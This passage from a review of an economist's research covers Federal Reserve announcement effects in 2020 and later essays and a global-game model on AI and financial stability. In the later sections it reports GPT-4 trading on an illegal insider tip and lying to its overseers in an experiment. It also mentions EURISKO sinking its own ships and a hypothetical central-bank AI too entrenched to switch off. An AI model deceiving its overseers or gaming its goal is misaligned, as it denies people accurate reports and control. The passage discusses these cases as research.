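The controls were Covid-19 cases, economic news and recent market volatility. The three γ coefficients measure how much fear changes when each factor rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying them by the average surprise that each type of policy caused gives the effect of a typical announcement. The table shows this effect for three types of policy, using the coefficients Bevilacqua and colleagues published in 2026.

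| Type of announcement | Number | Effect on 1-month fear | Effect on 1-year fear | Effect on 8-year fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 10 | −0.012 | −0.027 | −0.005 |
| Interest rate decisions | 5 | +0.021 | +0.036 | +0.019 |
| Dollar lending to foreign central banks | 5 | +0.013 | +0.026 | +0.048 |

An effect of −0.027 would reduce the one-year figure from its 19 March level, a fall of 56.3%, to a fall of 55.1%. Asset purchases calmed the market, while interest rate decisions and dollar lending increased fear, although they were meant to help. The team suggests that investors interpreted emergency action as a sign that the Federal Reserve knew the economy was in worse shape than investors had thought.

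The announcements themselves probably moved the market. When the team replaced the true announcement times with random times on the same days, the relationship with fear disappeared. At 16 ordinary policy meetings before the pandemic, surprises had much smaller effects, which suggests that a central bank can't judge its crisis tools from calm periods.

The effects of individual policies are harder to separate. At 5 p.m. on Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, announced asset purchases, improved its dollar lending, expanded other loans and encouraged banks to use their capital buffers, so a single price change reflects all these measures. The team report similar results without that Sunday, but excluding it leaves only four interest rate decisions. The 2026 paper also describes a rise in the third factor as a widening of the gap between long-term and short-term rates in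 one passage and as a narrowing in another. Most of the long-term effect of dollar lending comes through this factor, so the explanation for that effect is less certain than the estimate of its size.

In the SRC version, the team warned that asset purchases could create moral hazard, meaning that investors take more risk because they expect the central bank to rescue them. The 2026 version drops the term but keeps the concern that cheaper long-term protection distorts incentives. The estimates support this only weakly, because the calming effect of asset purchases has almost vanished at eight years and option prices do not show whether anyone took more risk as a result.

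## Essays and theory on artificial intelligence with Jon Danielsson

Uthemann's work on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of essays and one theoretical model, and uses no trading records. It is about what happens when banks and their regulators let machines make decisions.

Danielsson and Uthemann were colleagues at the SRC for three years before they published anything on AI. Their column *Europe's proposed capital markets union* (Danielsson, Micheler and colleagues, 2015) dealt with technology more broadly and did not mention AI. They argued that small European firms relied too heavily on banks, which supplied over 80% of their financing, and that regulators should make room for newer sources of money such as crowdfunding. They also warned that the new lenders might all take the same risks without anyone noticing until a crisis, a worry that became central to the later work.

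In November 2017 the SRC published the first joint paper on AI, *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2017). The paper opens its discussion with Google's AlphaGo Zero, which had recently taught itself the board game Go in three days from the rules alone. It does not explain how the three came to the subject.

The page *Artificial Intelligence and financial stability* on Danielsson's website, Models and Risk, lists 17 texts and talks without naming their authors, so it is easy to credit Uthemann with too many of them. Danielsson wrote at least four of the columns alone, including *Artificial Intelligence and the Stability of Markets*, from the same month as the joint paper, and *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, from 2023, which has nearly the same title as a joint column from 2020.

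### Routine supervision and rare crises

The 2017 paper distinguishes microprudential regulation, the supervision of individual institutions, from macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole system stable. The authors expected AI to do well at microprudential work because data are plentiful, the rules are written down, and mistakes do little harm and soon become apparent. A supervisor can also deal with one bank or one trading position at a time. Developers were already turning the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority into a program that could answer questions about compliance.

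Macroprudential policy has none of these advantages. Using a database from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, the authors calculated that a member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic crisis only once every 42 years, so a program that learns from examples has few to use. Pooling countries provides more examples. At that rate, the OECD's 35 members in 2017 would have about eight crises a decade between them, but many of the crises struck together in 2008. The authors also argue that each crisis differs in its details from earlier ones because banks and regulators learn from their mistakes, and pooling does not solve that problem.

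Their other main argument concerns the SRC's central theme, endogenous risk, which comes from within the financial system and hardly appears in the data until a crisis begins. Past data are a better guide to exogenous risk, which comes from outside the system, like an asteroid strike. The authors estimate that if half of all American subprime borrowers had defaulted in 2008, lenders would have lost less than $250 billion. US shares lost about $600 billion on a single day in October 1987, with almost no effect on the wider economy. The smaller subprime loss did more harm because banks had packaged the mortgages into complicated securities, often with hidden promises to supply cash if the market dried up. This information was scattered across many institutions, and the authors thought an AI might have understood every piece but was unlikely to put them all together.

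The 1987 crash does not fit this distinction well. In 2017 the authors used it as an example of a known, exogenous risk. Danielsson and Uthemann later blamed it on trading programs that sold because prices were falling and so pushed them down further. That makes the crash endogenous by their own definition. Endogenous losses can evidently be large without doing lasting damage. The damage must also depend on who bears the losses and how much those people have borrowed.

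AI could add to endogenous risk by making banks more alike. Danielsson and Uthemann reason that a set of data usually points to one best solution, and that better programs come closer to it. Banks would then see the same risks and sell the same assets at the same time. This is plausible for banks with similar business and regulation, but too strong as a general rule, since a pension fund and a hedge fund with identical forecasts should still hold different assets.

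Traders could also exploit an AI supervisor. Its rules are public and change slowly, and it reacts predictably. A trader needs to find only one gap, while the supervisor has to watch the entire system. The supervisor could defend itself by reacting at random or changing the rules, but the authors doubted that any authority would allow this.

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann published the revised argument in a journal in 2022 as *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. By then, some of their 2017 statements about AI's limits were out of date. They had expected AI to do less well at games in which players hide information, but in 2019 a program became better than humans at multiplayer poker, a result the 2022 article cites. They had also seen no obvious way for officials to discuss a decision with an AI as they would with a human expert. Language models have since made such conversations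 ordinary, although a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

According to the 2022 article, AI at the time was far from able to reason about causes or about a system as a whole. As of 2026, this is no longer true of AI in general. The parts of the argument that still hold are more about finance than AI: crises are rare, authorities keep data from each other, and nobody knows how the politicians and bankers of the next crisis will react.

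### From warning to adoption

*Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, a March 2020 VoxEU column that the Systemic Risk Centre lists among Uthemann's publications, describes a hypothetical Bank of England Bot called BoB. BoB does an excellent job on 999 days out of 1,000, so officials trust it with more and more. On the remaining day it does something no human would do, but by then too much depends on it for the Bank to switch it off safely.

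The column compares this to EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which nobody had told it not to do. The 2017 paper presented the same event as a widely repeated story about a US Navy AI. The later texts correct this and name the program's creator, Douglas Lenat.

In 2022 Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann concluded that authorities should heavily scrutinise any macroprudential use of AI and reject it if problems arose. By 2023 Danielsson and Uthemann no longer thought that refusal would last. Their paper that year, *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argues that AI will spread through regulators' offices by stealth because it is cheap and usually right. A rule that AI may only advise would not help much, the paper argues, because an AI that offers officials one plan that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous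 has in effect made the decision.

Danielsson and Uthemann describe four ways in which AI could destabilise finance: people may misuse it, users may trust it on questions it knows little about, it may pursue its goals in ways its owners did not intend, and a few suppliers may dominate the market. As an example of unintended behaviour, they cite an experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told the language model GPT-4 that insider trading was unacceptable and then gave it an illegal tip. GPT-4 traded on the tip and lied to its overseers.

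The paper also offers six criteria for deciding where regulators can use AI: how much data there is, how often the rules change, how clear the objectives are, whether one official could decide alone, whether responsibility is clear, and how much damage a mistake would do. Using their own judgement, the authors rate fraud detection as well suited to AI on all six criteria and a global crisis as poorly suited on all six. Most of these ratings depend on the task and would be the same for a weak AI as for a strong one, so they give little guidance on when a better system should get more responsibility.

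Danielsson presented the work to central bankers and regulators, including in a keynote at the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system. In the slides, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Danielsson, 2023), he credits it as joint work with Uthemann. In 2024 the two also published four columns on VoxEU, a website where economists write about policy.

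### A model of runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) made the argument mathematical in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, which the *Journal of Financial Stability* accepted in 2025. They model a run as a global game, in which many players with slightly different information each decide whether to join an action that succeeds only if enough others join.

Each investor either stays in the market or runs, by selling assets or withdrawing money. Staying costs *c*, such as the interest on a loan that finances the investment, and brings in *b* if there is no crisis. Running brings in nothing and costs nothing. The strength of the financial system is θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who get out, *a*, is at least as large as θ. A share μ of the investors are AI systems, which always get out if they run. The others are human and get out with probability *p*. If they fail,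 they are in the same position as if they had stayed. A crisis then occurs whenever θ is below

θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

The article takes this formula from earlier work by the economists Sakovics and Steiner, but it can be derived in a few steps. An investor whose information leaves them exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others have more worrying information or less, so they consider any share of investors trying to run, from none to all, equally likely. If everyone tries, the share who get out is *M* = (1 − μ)*p* + μ, the humans who succeed plus all the AI systems. The share who get out is therefore equally likely to be anything between 0 and *M*, so the chance that it stays below θ* is θ*/*M*. Staying is worth *b* times that chance, minus *c*. For an undecided investor this must equal zero, so θ*/*M* = *c*/*b*, and multiplying both sides by *M* gives the formula.

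This works only if *a* is the share of investors who actually get out. The article defines *a* as the share who decide to run, which would remove *p* from the formula. A failed attempt to get out is no worse than staying, so a human who may fail faces the same choice as an AI system.

Suppose staying pays twice what it costs, so *c*/*b* = 0.5. The table shows θ* for different values of *p* and different shares of AI investors.

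| Chance that a human gets out, *p* | No AI investors | Half AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If *p* is 0.6, a system with a strength of 0.35 survives when all investors are human but not when half are AI. If humans always get out, the share of AI investors makes no difference. In this part of the model, AI is dangerous only because it makes leaving easier, and a faster banking app for humans would have the same effect.

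The precision of investors' information also affects how many of them run. Suppose everyone can get out, so θ* is 0.5, and private signals about θ are spread evenly up to 0.1 either side of the truth. If the true strength is 0.55, a quarter of investors receive a signal below 0.5 and run needlessly. If AI narrows the spread to 0.025 either side, none do. At a true strength of 0.45, three quarters run with the wide spread and everyone runs with the narrow one. More precise private signals therefore prevent needless withdrawals from a sound system and make runs on a weak one complete, but they do not make crises more frequent, because the threshold is 0.5 with either spread.

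A public signal has a different effect because investors can use it to coordinate. If it is precise enough compared with the private signals, there may no longer be a single threshold. At some levels of strength, investors stay if they expect the others to stay and run if they expect the others to run. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI makes this more likely, because competing systems learn from the same suppliers' data and have similar designs. But they also assume that AI improves private signals, which has the opposite effect. The article does not measure which effect is larger, although Uthemann's study of consensus prices shows that economists can sometimes estimate how much traders learn about each other from a public signal.

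Nothing in the model comes from data. The model also doesn't measure time, and speed enters only as the chance of getting out. The article's claim that a crisis could take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks therefore rests on other evidence, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs contributed to a very brief collapse in US share prices. The authors also conclude, as they had already written in 2017, that AI will reduce everyday price movements and make extreme ones worse. The effect of private signals is consistent with this, but the model cannot show it because it contains no prices.

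### Proposals for central banks

In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue for automatic liquidity facilities because two outcomes are possible. If investors know that the central bank will supply cash once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they gain nothing from a strategy that pays off only if prices fall further. The facility would have to open without waiting for a committee to meet, because a fast run could be over by then. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest agreeing collateral in advance and valuing it at a discount, to protect the central bank and discourage reckless borrowing. They add that large firms outside banking might also need access.

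Most of the other proposals would help authorities find out what private AI is likely to do. Financial institutions would register the AI systems they use for critical functions. Regulators would acquire their own AI, probably through partnerships with private firms because building it themselves would cost too much. They would connect it to the banks' systems, so that it could query each bank's AI on how it would respond to, say, a 5% fall in bond prices. The regulator's AI would add up the responses, send the result to the banks' systems and repeat the query until it could determine where the market would end up. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise without such links, in two rounds.

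Authorities that cannot share confidential data could use federated learning. Each would train a model on its own data and share only the model's parameters, the numbers it had learned.

The automatic facility conflicts with the authors' 2022 warning that an AI regulator with fixed objectives would give traders public trigger points around which to coordinate, since the facility has such a trigger. It may still be worth having if it prevents runs. But a trader who owned the right assets could profit by pushing prices down far enough to set it off, and the model cannot be used to assess that risk because it does not include a central bank. The links between AI systems have a similar weakness, because a bank's AI may give whatever answer suits the bank, just as GPT-4 lied about the illegal tip. The article does not explain how a regulator would check the answers.

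None of these proposals is Bank of Canada policy. The 2020 column, 2022 article, 2023 paper and both 2025 texts state that their views are not necessarily the Bank's.

### Responses

When the finance blog Naked Capitalism reposted two of Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 columns, its editors added brief critical comments at the top. One editor pointed out above *AI Financial Crises* that automated selling had already caused the crash of 1987. Another asked above *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* whether "a bullshit generator" was really a "rational maximising agent", Danielsson and Uthemann's definition of AI.

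Danielsson and Uthemann cite the 1987 crash themselves, so the open question is what AI adds. They answer in the journal article that older high-frequency trading programs pursued narrow goals in one security or a few related ones, and exchanges could contain them by halting trading. An AI that works across many markets could learn to anticipate the halt and trade elsewhere. The other comment challenges an assumption behind all the joint work, that AI pursues its goals consistently, which language models do not always do. However, the run formula requires only that AI investors leave when leaving pays and get out more reliably than people.

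In Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024), other economists also conclude that current AI will probably amplify existing threats, but they recommend adapting familiar tools such as capital and liquidity requirements.

The scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board published a report on AI in December 2025. *AI and systemic risk*, a column by the report's authors in World Commerce Review, cites Danielsson and Uthemann in a list of earlier research. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a policy note based on the report, names market concentration, uniform models and the difficulty of monitoring among the features of AI that matter for systemic risk. Danielsson and Uthemann had stressed all three, but so many economists were writing about AI and financial stability by then that the overlap is weak evidence of their influence.
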